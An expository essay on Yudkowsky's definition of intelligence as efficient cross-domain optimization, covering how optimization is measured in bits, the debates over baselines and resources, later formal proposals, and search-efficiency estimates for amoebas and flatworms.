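# Intelligence as optimization power per unit of resources across domains

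## The definition and where it came from

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, proposed that intelligence is the ability to steer outcomes toward what one prefers, across many kinds of problem, while using few resources. He shortened this to "efficient cross-domain optimization". He wanted a definition that would fit a person, a beaver, a chess program or an economy equally well, so it does not depend on consciousness, understanding or test scores.

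Yudkowsky defined intelligence this way with a particular argument in mind. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias* alongside the economist Robin Hanson. The two disagreed about the Singularity, roughly the question of what happens once machines take over the work of improving machines. To argue productively about how fast intelligence might grow, they needed to be able to say what more intelligence would mean.

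### What the words mean

An optimization process is anything, with or without a mind, that reliably moves outcomes toward the top of some preference ordering, which is a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives two examples. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, steered the board into winning positions while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Natural selection produces organisms far better at copying themselves than anything a random string of DNA would build. Yudkowsky first set out the measure in a 2008 post, *Optimization*, and explained in the comments why he spoke of processes rather than optimizers. He wanted to include natural selection, and he thought that large human achievements seldom belong to one person, since a nuclear power plant, for example, requires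 an economy and a history of science.

The ranking is that of the system being measured, and the person measuring need not agree with it. Yudkowsky noted that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good. The ranking must be consistent, though. In evolutionary biology, gene variant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. A population that cycles through these variants is not moving up any ranking, so he would not count the cycling as optimization.

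A domain is a class of problems counted as one when adding up performance. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can do the other's job. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Like the bee, Deep Blue worked in only one domain, chess. Yudkowsky's other example was the tiger, which will chase a man who runs and wait below if he climbs a tree, but has no defense against poisoned meat.

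Resources are whatever optimizing uses up that could have gone to something else, such as time, computation, memory, energy, trials, or money. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, defined a resource as anything that can serve several goals, where using it for one takes it away from the others. The reader concluded that what counts as a resource depends on one's ultimate goals. This is a problem for a measure meant to compare systems with different aims, because a material that is valuable to one system may be worthless to another.

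The word "efficient" distinguishes human engineering from natural selection. Both work across domains, but engineers are faster and need far less computation. Yudkowsky suspected that people manage this by abstracting over the search space, which means reasoning about whole classes of candidates instead of trying them one at a time. He left this hypothesis about humans out of the definition, so a system that was equally efficient by another method would score just as well.

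### The posts of 2008

Yudkowsky published *Optimization* on September 13, 2008. He expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence" in later posts, and he used a Toyota Corolla to explain. The car has something like 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver worse than the Corolla does. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for example, would usually leave the car without air conditioning. The designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space. One can measure how small the target is by taking the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one and converting it to bits with a logarithm, so a one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits. Yudkowsky added that the Corolla is optimized but not optimal, since better cars are possible.

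Yudkowsky recalled a senior AI researcher who had once suggested rating an AI system by its memory, its processing power and the bandwidth of its senses. He objected that these resources should count against the system rather than in its favor. He borrowed the objection from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held that programmers should think of lines of code as lines spent. A program that needs a warehouse of processors to do what another does on a laptop is not the smarter of the two. Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimization power and dividing it by the resources used. Alternatively, he suggested asking how much earlier cognitive work it takes to get the same result with the same resources or fewer. Either way, he wrote, intelligence "is efficient optimization." This definition did not yet mention domains.

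*Measuring Optimization Power*, posted on October 27, makes ten numbered points. Nine deal with measuring optimization in bits and how to use that measure, and the tenth is a single sentence identifying intelligence with efficient cross-domain optimization. Hanson commented that it was not yet clear what set this apart from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that would otherwise be unlikely. It is a good question, because a fool with a billion dollars can hire engineers and reach very unlikely goals. Another reader called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever people designed, but that leaves open whose intelligence the bits should be credited to. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits of raw optimization power in some arbitrary domain, and that he would take the matter up in the next day's post.

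That post was *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. Yudkowsky argued there that when two equally intelligent systems compete with different resources, the one with more resources usually wins. He concluded that "optimization power" is enough to describe raw impact, and that the word "intelligence" is better kept for how well a system uses what it has. He considered this both necessary and sufficient for the wisest meaning of the word, and he closed with a shorter version, "computationally-frugal cross-domain future-steering". That version is narrower than what he had written before, because it counts only computation, whereas in September he had also counted time and materials when he judged the efficiency of natural selection. A system that uses little computation but wastes a great deal of steel would do well by the shorter version and badly by the earlier one.

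### What he wanted from a definition

Hanson also objected to dividing optimization power by resources. He preferred the economists' production function, which gives output as a function of inputs. Yudkowsky replied on October 29 with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. This is the most useful of the four posts for testing the definition, because in it he explained what a definition should do and admitted where his own fell short.

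He started from earlier definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 by his count: 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. He dismissed the first two groups as black boxes with human parts inside and quoted three definitions from the last. Legg and Hutter's own was about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and was the informal version of a mathematical measure called universal intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence as "the ability to optimally use limited resources—including time—to achieve goals". In 1991, the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had defined it as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks to observers beforehand like "an immense search space".

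Kurzweil's definition includes limited resources. Lenat and Feigenbaum's includes speed and a search space, which it describes only as "immense". Directly after quoting them, Yudkowsky wrote that this was about as close as one could get to his own notion "without actually measuring optimization power in bits". Neither definition mentions breadth either, but the missing measurement was the difference he cared about. Suppose one solution scores 80 and another scores 40. One cannot tell from the scores alone whether the first is twice as impressive or hardly different. Measuring how rare 80-point solutions are gives an answer of sorts, in bits, a unit that also applies to systems with very different preferences.

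His criteria ran from A to H, and five of them come back whenever someone proposes a way to measure intelligence along these lines:

- The definition should not be tied to humans. Yudkowsky imagined the Wright brothers designing their airplane around a "Fly-Q" test with the average pigeon as its standard. An IQ test has the same trouble with anything that is not a person.
- It should allow comparison between systems that want different things. This rules out average utility as the measure. Utilities, the numbers that express how much a system values each outcome, have no natural zero or unit. Add 3 to all of them, or multiply them all by 5, and the system's choices stay the same.
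- An observer should be able to recognize intelligence by watching, without presuming what the system wants or even that it wants anything. This takes some bias toward simple goals. Otherwise every lottery draw is evidence of a lottery that wanted exactly those six numbers.
- Creative shortcuts should count. In real life nothing stops a chess player from plucking the opponent's queen off the board, and a definition that lives inside the rules of one game would miss it.
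- Anything that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star to collect its energy, should score very high. Something that could not build a wooden wagon, given hands and the wish to, should not.

One of the other three was that a definition should separate what intelligence does from what it looks like. He thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, failed here. A perfect copy of a bird will certainly fly, but it doesn't help anyone build an airplane. Another was that the definition should give a quantity rather than a yes or no. The last was that an actual test should be able to measure intelligence, but he gave this one up. He wrote that it conflicts with comparing systems that have different goals and with respecting shortcuts, and that nobody can calculate optimization power on a real-world problem anyway. He regarded optimization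 power as an ideal for cruder methods to approximate. This is a large concession, because a benchmark is an actual test, and whoever writes one has to fix the goal in advance and usually has to forbid the equivalent of grabbing the queen.

### Adoption, and an admission

Within four years, others at Yudkowsky's institute were using the definition. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's overview of the arguments about self-improving machines, defines intelligence for its purposes as "an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization of the world" according to the agent's own preferences. It puts all the parts of the definition into one sentence and gives no formula.

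In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) defined intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, and presented this as MIRI's "(still imprecise!) working definition". He reasoned that if two agents are about equally able to achieve their goals, but one needs far more resources to do it, the other seems to be optimizing more intelligently.

Muehlhauser, however, used "optimization power" to mean Legg and Hutter's idea of success at goals across many environments, so the numerator already included breadth. Yudkowsky's bits, by contrast, describe one outcome in one space of possibilities and need a further rule to cover several domains. In a footnote, Muehlhauser sketched a precise version, which would need a fixed distribution of preferences, a fixed distribution of environments and a penalty for resource use. He would give more weight to what people care about, so that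 skill at science counts for more than skill at abstract art, and success in the solar system counts for more than success inside a black hole.

By then, Yudkowsky had doubts about his own definition. He wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that he had invented it for other work and that it might not suit reasoning about machines that improve themselves, because the narrowness of the target a search hits corresponds poorly to most of what the historical record contains. To pose the question, he was content to point to the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

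Yudkowsky conceded early on, under pressure from Hanson, that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that he had included the division just to have some measure of efficiency, and that it was more a reminder to pay attention to resources than a way to calculate a figure. He might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better on the same resources and many pairs have no ranking at all. A reader named Toby complained under the post that Yudkowsky had given no precise example even of the components, and judged the proposal no more precise than Legg and Hutter's. It was if anything less precise, since Legg and Hutter had an equation for their whole measure and Yudkowsky had one only for the bits of optimization.

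Calculating a number from the definition requires three decisions that the 2008 posts leave open. The first is how to measure optimization in bits. This takes a preference ordering and a baseline weighting of the outcomes that would occur without optimization, and the same achievement is worth more or fewer bits under different weightings. The second is how to account for resources, since computation, time and trials have no common unit, and division might be the wrong operation even if they did. The third is how to combine results across domains. Comparing a chess program with an engineer requires deciding where one domain ends and the next begins, and how much weight each should get.

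## Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization takes two inputs. One is the system's preference ordering. The other is a baseline measure, which gives each possible outcome the probability it would have if nothing were optimizing. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(all outcomes at least as good as x)

where P is the baseline measure. To work it out, one ranks the outcomes, collects x together with everything level with it or above it, adds up their baseline probabilities, takes the logarithm to base 2 and reverses the sign. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

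Suppose someone wants to open a lock with four dials, which has 10,000 possible codes. If one code opens it and the baseline makes every code equally likely, opening the lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance and scores 13.3 bits. If a hundred codes open it, the chance is 1 in 100 and the score falls to 6.6 bits. A wrong code scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good as a shut lock.

The formula needs the words "at least as good" because any particular code, say 7305, has a 1-in-10,000 chance of coming up. Without them, a person who dialed that code and failed would score as high as one who succeeded. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities can become too small to work with easily. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of randomly reordering a book's letters, which would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

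The logarithm also makes scores add up. Opening two independent locks is a 1-in-100,000,000 result, worth 26.6 bits, twice the 13.3 bits for one lock. This works neatly only for complete success. If a person opens just one of the two locks and does not care which, scoring the locks separately gives 13.3 bits and 0. Scoring them together gives 12.3 bits, because opening the other lock would have been just as good, which doubles the size of the target.

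Yudkowsky connected these bits to physical entropy. Suppose a switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires that uncertainty to move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, so total entropy does not fall. Because people care about the switch and not the photon, the world has still become more orderly relative to their preferences. A mind that cared equally about every photon could not achieve such a gain.

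### The choice of baseline

Opening a combination lock can count as almost any number of bits, depending on the baseline probability that it opens. Suppose the code is 1234. If the baseline is what people dial when they fiddle with a lock, and one person in ten tries 1234, opening it counts as 3.3 bits. If nobody touches the dials in the baseline, the lock never opens, so opening it counts as infinitely many bits. Yudkowsky described the baseline as the probabilities "in the absence of optimization", which fits an untouched lock at least as well as a randomly spun one.

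The score also depends on the size of the space, sometimes for no good reason. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the 2008 posts, objected that many search spaces have no limit, and that making a space bigger need not make the problem harder. A program that tries to print the smallest whole number it can, and prints 0, scores 33.2 bits if its printer can handle ten digits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66.4 bits for the same work. The score goes up when the added possibilities are mostly worse than the result. Adding two dummy dials to the lock, however, would multiply both the total number of codes and the number of working codes by 100, so the score would stay at 13.3 bits.

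In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott calls the baseline a default distribution. It can describe what one expects if one does nothing or takes some default action. A commenter replied that finding the right default distribution was the entire problem. For example, a baseline can reflect that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert by making them less probable in the desert. But whoever writes that baseline must already know how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is close to what the bits were supposed to measure.

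Another difficulty is removing the system from the world while leaving everything else unchanged. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but can predict the arrival. In the natural baseline, the friend turns at random at every junction. This is not what the passenger believes, because the passenger expects a competent driver to reach the airport whichever way the next turn goes. Constructing the baseline means ignoring the driver's competence while keeping what is known about the streets, which requires already knowing which part of the world is doing the optimizing.

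Another commenter on MacDermott's post worried that an optimizer would stop being one for someone who understood its inner workings, because its results would no longer be surprising. The reply in the thread was that one calculates the surprise by assuming no optimizer is present, so knowing how the optimizer works doesn't change the score. I think that resolves this worry, but it does mean that the score depends on somebody's probabilities as well as on the lock.

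Yudkowsky also wanted the number of bits to serve as evidence, so that a highly optimized event would strongly suggest an optimizer. One of his readers noticed a flaw that statisticians know from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance alone, but judging whether an optimizer is present also requires the probability of the result if there is one. For example, if any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only 1 time in 1,024.

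Any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we assume a mind that wanted exactly that string, the same problem as with the lottery that wanted its six numbers. Yudkowsky's remedy was to assume a goal only when stating it shortens the full description of events, and for the coin flips, stating the goal takes as many bits as it saves. He also ruled out cases where a description without goals does as well, so a coin that always lands heads does not "want" to land heads. A reader asked whether the principle of least action, which picks out the paths that moving bodies follow, would count as infinitely intelligent, and the same rule excludes it.

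### Scoring plans and repeated runs

The formula scores the actual outcome, so someone who guesses the code on the first try by luck still gets the full 13.3 bits. Scoring the plan instead requires the probability of each possible outcome and a utility function rather than a ranking. Suppose five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One plan gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Which plan is better depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B.

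Yudkowsky scores a plan by taking the share of all possible plans that have equal or higher expected utility, given what the evaluator knows, and converting that share to bits. This requires a second baseline, over plans. He warned in *Optimization* that an evaluator will underrate a planner who has better information. The sign of this is that the planner's results keep turning out better than the evaluator expected.

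A simpler method in MacDermott's post is to average the bits over the outcomes a plan might produce. This needs only a ranking of outcomes, but it can favor the wrong plan. For example, three outcomes might be equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A safe plan that always gets the 3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with even chances of 4 and 0 has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Doing nothing and accepting whichever outcome occurs averages 0.72 bits, also more than the safe plan.

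Another problem is that repeating a task adds bits even if the optimizer gets no better at it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a simplified Rubik's cube with eight states and a machine that always solves it. One run scores 3 bits and two runs score 6, because bits add across independent systems and two separate cubes are independent. By the same arithmetic, a person who opens the same lock every morning for a year scores about 4,850 bits.

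Dividing by the number of runs removes the inflation, but an average over a few runs can still be misleading. The commenter's second machine sometimes stops at the second-best state, and in three runs it scores 2, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 7/3, but bad luck may have put this below the machine's long-run average. The commenter therefore suggested distinguishing the bits a system exerts on one occasion from the number it would exert on average over the long run. Only the long-run average describes the machine itself, and estimating it takes repeated observation.

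### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who had devised universal intelligence with Marcus Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on *Optimization* that target size is the wrong thing to measure, because a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to hit if the space slopes smoothly toward it. Hitting a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible if the space has little structure, or if its structure leads the search astray.

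Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the simple example of finding the point closest to the origin. If points have 100 coordinates with 1,024 possible values each, finding the right one counts as 1,000 bits of optimization. A program that moves each coordinate toward zero will find it almost at once, and each further coordinate adds 10 bits while making the problem barely harder.

Toby, the reader who complained about the lack of worked examples, offered one himself. Suppose the task is to output 10 million bits so that no two neighbors are the same. Only two strings qualify, the one that starts 0101 and the one that starts 1010, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. Now suppose the 10 million bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. That is much harder, but it scores less because more strings qualify. Toby guessed that there were millions of times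 as many pleasant songs. A factor of a million lowers the score by only about 20 bits, so on his figures the two tasks score almost the same, and the measure still doesn't reflect how much harder the song is.

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* makes the same point with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Suppose the answer takes 100 million bits to write down, exactly two strings are correct, and all strings are equally likely. The formula then gives a correct answer the same score as a string of 100 million alternating bits.

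Yudkowsky answered Toby that the alternating bits look easy because humans see, without noticing any effort, the short program that solves them. A mind that missed the pattern might struggle with every bit and might find singing MP3s easy. If one could only try random strings on a black box that accepts or rejects them, the alternating bits would be the harder task. That is true, but Toby posed a different problem. Someone who knows the rule doesn't have to search blindly, and even a box that reported how many neighboring bits differed would make the alternating string easy to find.

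He replied to Legg that a searcher could use a baseline that gives more weight to the places it looks first, as people look for their keys where they are most likely to be. An "obvious" solution would then have a high baseline probability and earn few bits. But he thought that anyone who replaced equal weights with such a baseline was bringing their own intelligence into the problem. He also thought that effort is a poor guide to optimization. Keeping a heart beating takes no felt effort, even though the brainstem and a large network of genes are constantly regulating the body.

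Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that he knew most of this from his own work, and that the only way to deny his point was to believe strongly in the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. If every conceivable problem were equally likely, a smooth slope would not help on average, and the size of the target might be the only thing to measure. But real problems have structure that a good search method exploits.

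Yudkowsky then distinguished three quantities: the difficulty of a problem, meaning the mental effort it seems to need; the optimization power exerted in solving it; and the intelligence used in solving it. What counts as trivial depends on the solver's intelligence, and how much the solver can accomplish depends on its resources. Legg ended the exchange by objecting that Yudkowsky had offered the bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", but a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could score very high without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

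Yudkowsky's distinction justifies using bits to describe results, but it doesn't answer Legg's complaint that they fail as a measure of minds. If one button brings about the best possible world and another delivers a taco, pressing either takes the same effort, but the effects on the world are very different, and it is reasonable to have a measure of that difference. Bits can also be used to compare two systems that face the same problem with the same baseline. But a score of 1,000 bits on Goetz's problem doesn't necessarily reflect as much ability as the same score on a hard problem. Dividing by resources would only favor the system that solved the easy problem, because solving it takes so few resources.

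A system can also score too low. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. A fair coin avoids heads about half the time anyway, so success is worth about one bit (the reader put it slightly below one, presumably because a coin can land on its edge). The AI might vaporize the coin and build a Dyson sphere to power an endless search for signs that the coin still exists, and it would still score about one bit.

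Scoring the AI's plan helps somewhat. Few plans make heads as unlikely as this one does, so the plan might score many bits. But melting the coin in a furnace would do nearly as well, so the AI would get its extra bits for a tiny gain in certainty. The underlying problem is that no system can score more than the bits in its best outcome, so a system whose goal is easily satisfied has a low maximum score, however capable it is.

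### Later proposals

In *How to Measure Optimisation Power*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) pointed out that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI's solution might score ten thousand bits higher than the human one but be only slightly better, and he did not think such an AI was one to fear. A commenter replied that some problems leave little room for improvement. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%.

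Another commenter restated Legg's objection with two tasks. The first is to find the number that must be added to a known number to reach a required total, which takes only subtraction. The second is the satisfiability problem, which is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. No known method solves it quickly in every case. If both tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed, an oracle for satisfiability would score no higher than a pocket calculator doing the subtraction.

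Several people tried to include utilities in the measure, so that large improvements would count for more than small ones. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by expected utility itself. By this measure, a rise from 10 to 11 is a gain of 10%. Adding 90 to every utility changes none of the system's choices, but it turns the same improvement into a rise from 100 to 101, or 1%. *What Is Optimization Power, Formally?* (2014) called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive. It criticized Yudkowsky's formula more strongly, describing it as ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague idea and no help in measuring the pace of AI development.

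MacDermott tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score depends on what share of the baseline's expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This fails in simple cases. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the middle one scores zero bits, because all the utility above the minimum comes from outcomes at least that good. It would score zero even if it were worth 3.99. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score of the outcome worth 3 to 0.58 bits, almost exactly what plain counting gives. MacDermott notes this sensitivity to an impossible bad outcome, but incorrectly describes it as pushing the score toward zero.

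MacDermott's post also examines a more elegant idea from John Wentworth, which is to turn the utility function into a probability distribution where each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. With a code designed for that distribution, raising expected utility by one unit shortens the average description of the outcome by one bit. But multiplying all the utilities by ten also multiplies the number of bits saved by ten, so the unit is still arbitrary.

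There is a mathematical reason why these attempts kept failing. Suppose a measure has to meet six demands:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by a positive number leaves the score alone.
- Adding a constant to every utility leaves it alone too.
- A plan that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- A plan with higher expected utility always scores higher.
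- Choosing between two plans at random gives the corresponding average of their scores.

Any measure that meets all six demands is expected utility with its zero at the baseline and some choice of unit. Under the averaging demand, a plan's score is the average of a number attached to each outcome. Those numbers must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do, so by a standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, they can differ from the utilities only in zero and unit. The six demands are therefore consistent, but a measure that meets them reveals almost nothing that expected utility does not. In the lock example, one could choose the unit so that a certain opening is worth 13.3 bits, but a plan that works half the time would then have to score about half of that. Yudkowsky's average bits satisfy the two demands about rescaling and the one about averaging, but fail the other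 three.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging requirement. His score is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as well as the plan in expected utility, so a plan gets no credit for unnecessary disturbance. He measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, whose value depends on the order in which they are compared. In the order he chose, a plan that opens the lock half the time scores 1 bit, one that works 99% of the time scores 6.6, and one that always works scores infinity, so the score mostly measures reliability. In the opposite order, the plan that works half the time scores 5.6 bits and the one that always works scores 13.3, which is Yudkowsky's original figure.

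Others prefer to avoid utilities. One commenter on MacDermott's post argued that only agents need them, to choose between gambles, and that optimization is just movement up an ordering. Natural selection, for example, never compares gambles. But an ordering alone makes it hard to score a process over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains that ranks along a trajectory can't be averaged, so the evaluator must choose whether to use the lowest, highest or median rank. It suggests instead using Altair's later measure, absolute optimization, which is the number of bits needed to describe how far up the ordering a state is. This normally requires a probability distribution over states, which reintroduces the baseline.

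Researchers have continued to work on the definition but have not settled on a numerical measure. In *Order-Theoretic Optimization*, online by May 2025, the research group Dovetail bases its definition on order theory, the mathematics of rankings, and hopes to prove general theorems that apply to particular AI systems. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished draft online by March 2026, moves further from Yudkowsky. It speculates that people who discuss optimization in connection with AI risk really mean constraints that hold up under disturbance, arranged on two levels, with one set acting on the other.

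## Combining optimization with resources spent

Bits of optimization measure a result but not the resources used to reach it. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts the time, the resources or the number of candidates evaluated, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the bits by the resources used. Blind search is a good test of this ratio because it takes no skill. It draws candidates at random from the baseline measure and keeps the best one, so a sensible measure of efficiency should give it about the same low score however long it runs.

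### Bits divided by draws

Suppose the ranking has no ties and each draw uses one unit of resources. The first draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. It has a one-in-two chance of landing in the top half, which counts as at least one bit of optimization, a one-in-four chance of landing in the top quarter, which counts as at least two, and so on. The average is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

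Later draws help only if they beat everything before them. The tenth draw has a one-in-ten chance of doing that, since any of the ten is equally likely to be the best. When it succeeds, it lands at a random point between the old best and the top, so it adds another 1.44 bits on average. The tenth draw is therefore worth 0.144 bits and the hundredth 0.0144, and N draws together earn on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / ln 2 = H_N / ln 2 bits.

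The sum in brackets, H_N, is the N-th harmonic number. It grows without limit, but very slowly.

| Draws | Average bits | Bits per draw | Average bits minus log₂ of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 0.0108 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 0.00002 | 0.83 |

If we divide optimization power by resources spent, one random guess scores about 70,000 times as high as a million random guesses, so a random search gets its best score by stopping after one guess.

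All-or-nothing tasks don't have this problem. Someone who tries N different codes on the four-dial lock has an N-in-10,000 chance of opening it, so the average is 0.0013 bits per try whether N is ten or ten thousand. The quotient goes wrong when results vary in quality, as they do in designing cars or planning routes.

Dividing optimization power by resources also goes wrong for systems much better than blind search. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that exponentially more computing power lets a fixed chess program search only linearly deeper, and that its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, seems to rise linearly too. So when someone runs the same code on a computer twice as fast, the program plays better, but its rating per unit of computing power drops by nearly half.

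Yudkowsky mentioned chess while presenting the case for an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts ever more work into improving itself gets only logarithmic returns. Whether such returns are poor depends partly on the unit. Blind search gains only about one bit when it doubles its number of random draws, but each extra bit means hitting a target half the size. Blind search therefore gets constant returns if they are measured by the rarity of its results instead of in bits.

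### Bits beyond blind search

This suggests a repair, which is to divide first and take the logarithm afterwards. Blind search needs 2^b draws on average to match a result worth b bits. If a system got that result after trying n candidates, it saved a factor of 2^b / n, and in bits this is

log₂(2^b / n) = b − log₂ n.

A score of 10 bits beyond blind search means blind search would have needed about a thousand times as many tries. Blind search itself averages slightly above zero, and that average barely changes between a thousand draws and a million (see the last column of the table). Single runs scatter around the average by nearly two bits, so a score of one or two bits from a single run is no evidence of skill.

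In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky imagined two minds working in the same domain with the same utility function. One gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations and the other gets 80 bits from two trillion, so both have the same ratio of bits to operations. He conceded that the minds might not be equally well designed, and that the 80-bit mind was probably the better one, but he did not work out by how much.

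If each operation tests one candidate, the two minds' scores differ by 39 bits. The 40-bit mind scores 40 − 39.9, or 0.1 bits. Despite its positive score, it does slightly worse than blind search, since a trillion random draws average 40.7 bits. The 80-bit mind scores 80 − 40.9, or 39.1 bits, and blind search would need about 600 billion times as many draws to match it. If testing a candidate takes a thousand operations, both scores rise by 10 bits and the gap stays at 39.

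Using blind search as the zero point fits Yudkowsky's view of difficulty. He thought that some spaces are easier to search than others, but that no space has an absolute easiness except under random selection, his base case. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, while a person can look at the slope and its curvature and jump most of the way. He asked which of the two shows how easy the space is.

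The measure still requires counting candidates, and a system that calculates its answer may try only one. In Phil Goetz's problem of finding the point closest to the origin, a program that immediately writes down the origin scores the full 1,000 bits beyond blind search. Counting operations instead of candidates makes little difference, because even a million operations would subtract only 20 bits. Legg's objection that a very simple algorithm can score very high therefore still applies. The count also leaves out the work of building the system.

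Problems that split into independent parts cause another difficulty. Suppose someone opens two of the four-dial locks by trying codes, and each takes 5,000 tries. Scored separately, each lock gives 13.3 − 12.3, or 1 bit. Scored together, the pair gives 26.6 − log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The extra bits come from being able to tell when one lock is open and leaving it alone. A system should get credit for them if it had to discover that the problem splits in two. If the split is obvious, the fair comparison is with a blind searcher who also gets to keep the first lock open.

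### Search efficiency in amoebas and flatworms

Biologists have a use for a measure like this, because they disagree about whether organisms without brains can be intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define the search efficiency of an organism as

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's own search).

Each unit of K means a tenfold saving in resources compared with blind search, or 3.32 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, K is the same measure as bits beyond blind search, but with resources spent in place of the number of candidates. Those resources can be measured in joules or in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells burn, although both worked examples use time. The blind search must have the same moves available as the organism, use the same resources for each move, and face the same physical constraints. Otherwise K would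 partly measure a handicap imposed on the blind search.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's simpler example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometers, or ten cell lengths, away. They estimate from measurements of how unguided cells move that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster. K is therefore between 2.18 and 2.30, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits. Another standard formula for the duration of a random walk halves the estimated time, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

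An amoeba that makes the trip twice takes 200 seconds, against roughly 35,000 for the random walker, so K stays at about 2.2. This is an advantage over adding up bits, because repeating a task doesn't inflate the score. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K adds up over the stages of a search only where the overall saving is the product of the savings at each stage. Two trips in a row don't meet that condition, because their times add.

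The flatworm example is more ambitious. Barium chloride destroys the head of the planarian *Dugesia japonica* within three days in about 83% of worms. The worms then grow a new head that tolerates barium, and it is complete by day 37. About 2,700 genes are more or less active in the new head than in a normal one, some 2% of the total. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing one particular set of ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ sets of ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, going through them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. That gives a K of about 21, or 70 bits. (In one sentence they put the saving at ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their own ratio of 10²¹.)

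This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that tolerance requires changes in ten genes, a number nobody measured. If it requires changes in three particular genes, there are only 3.3 billion possible sets, the blind search takes 112 years, and K is 3. If it requires two, the search takes about 46 days, hardly longer than the worm takes, and K is 0.1. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their assumption very conservative, presumably because the worm changes 2,700 genes and they require only ten. But many of those changes may be consequences of a few others. The two also report that blocking one type of ion channel removes the acquired tolerance, which makes a small number plausible but doesn't prove that a few changes are enough. The estimate also assumes that only one set works. If a million sets worked, K would fall by 6.

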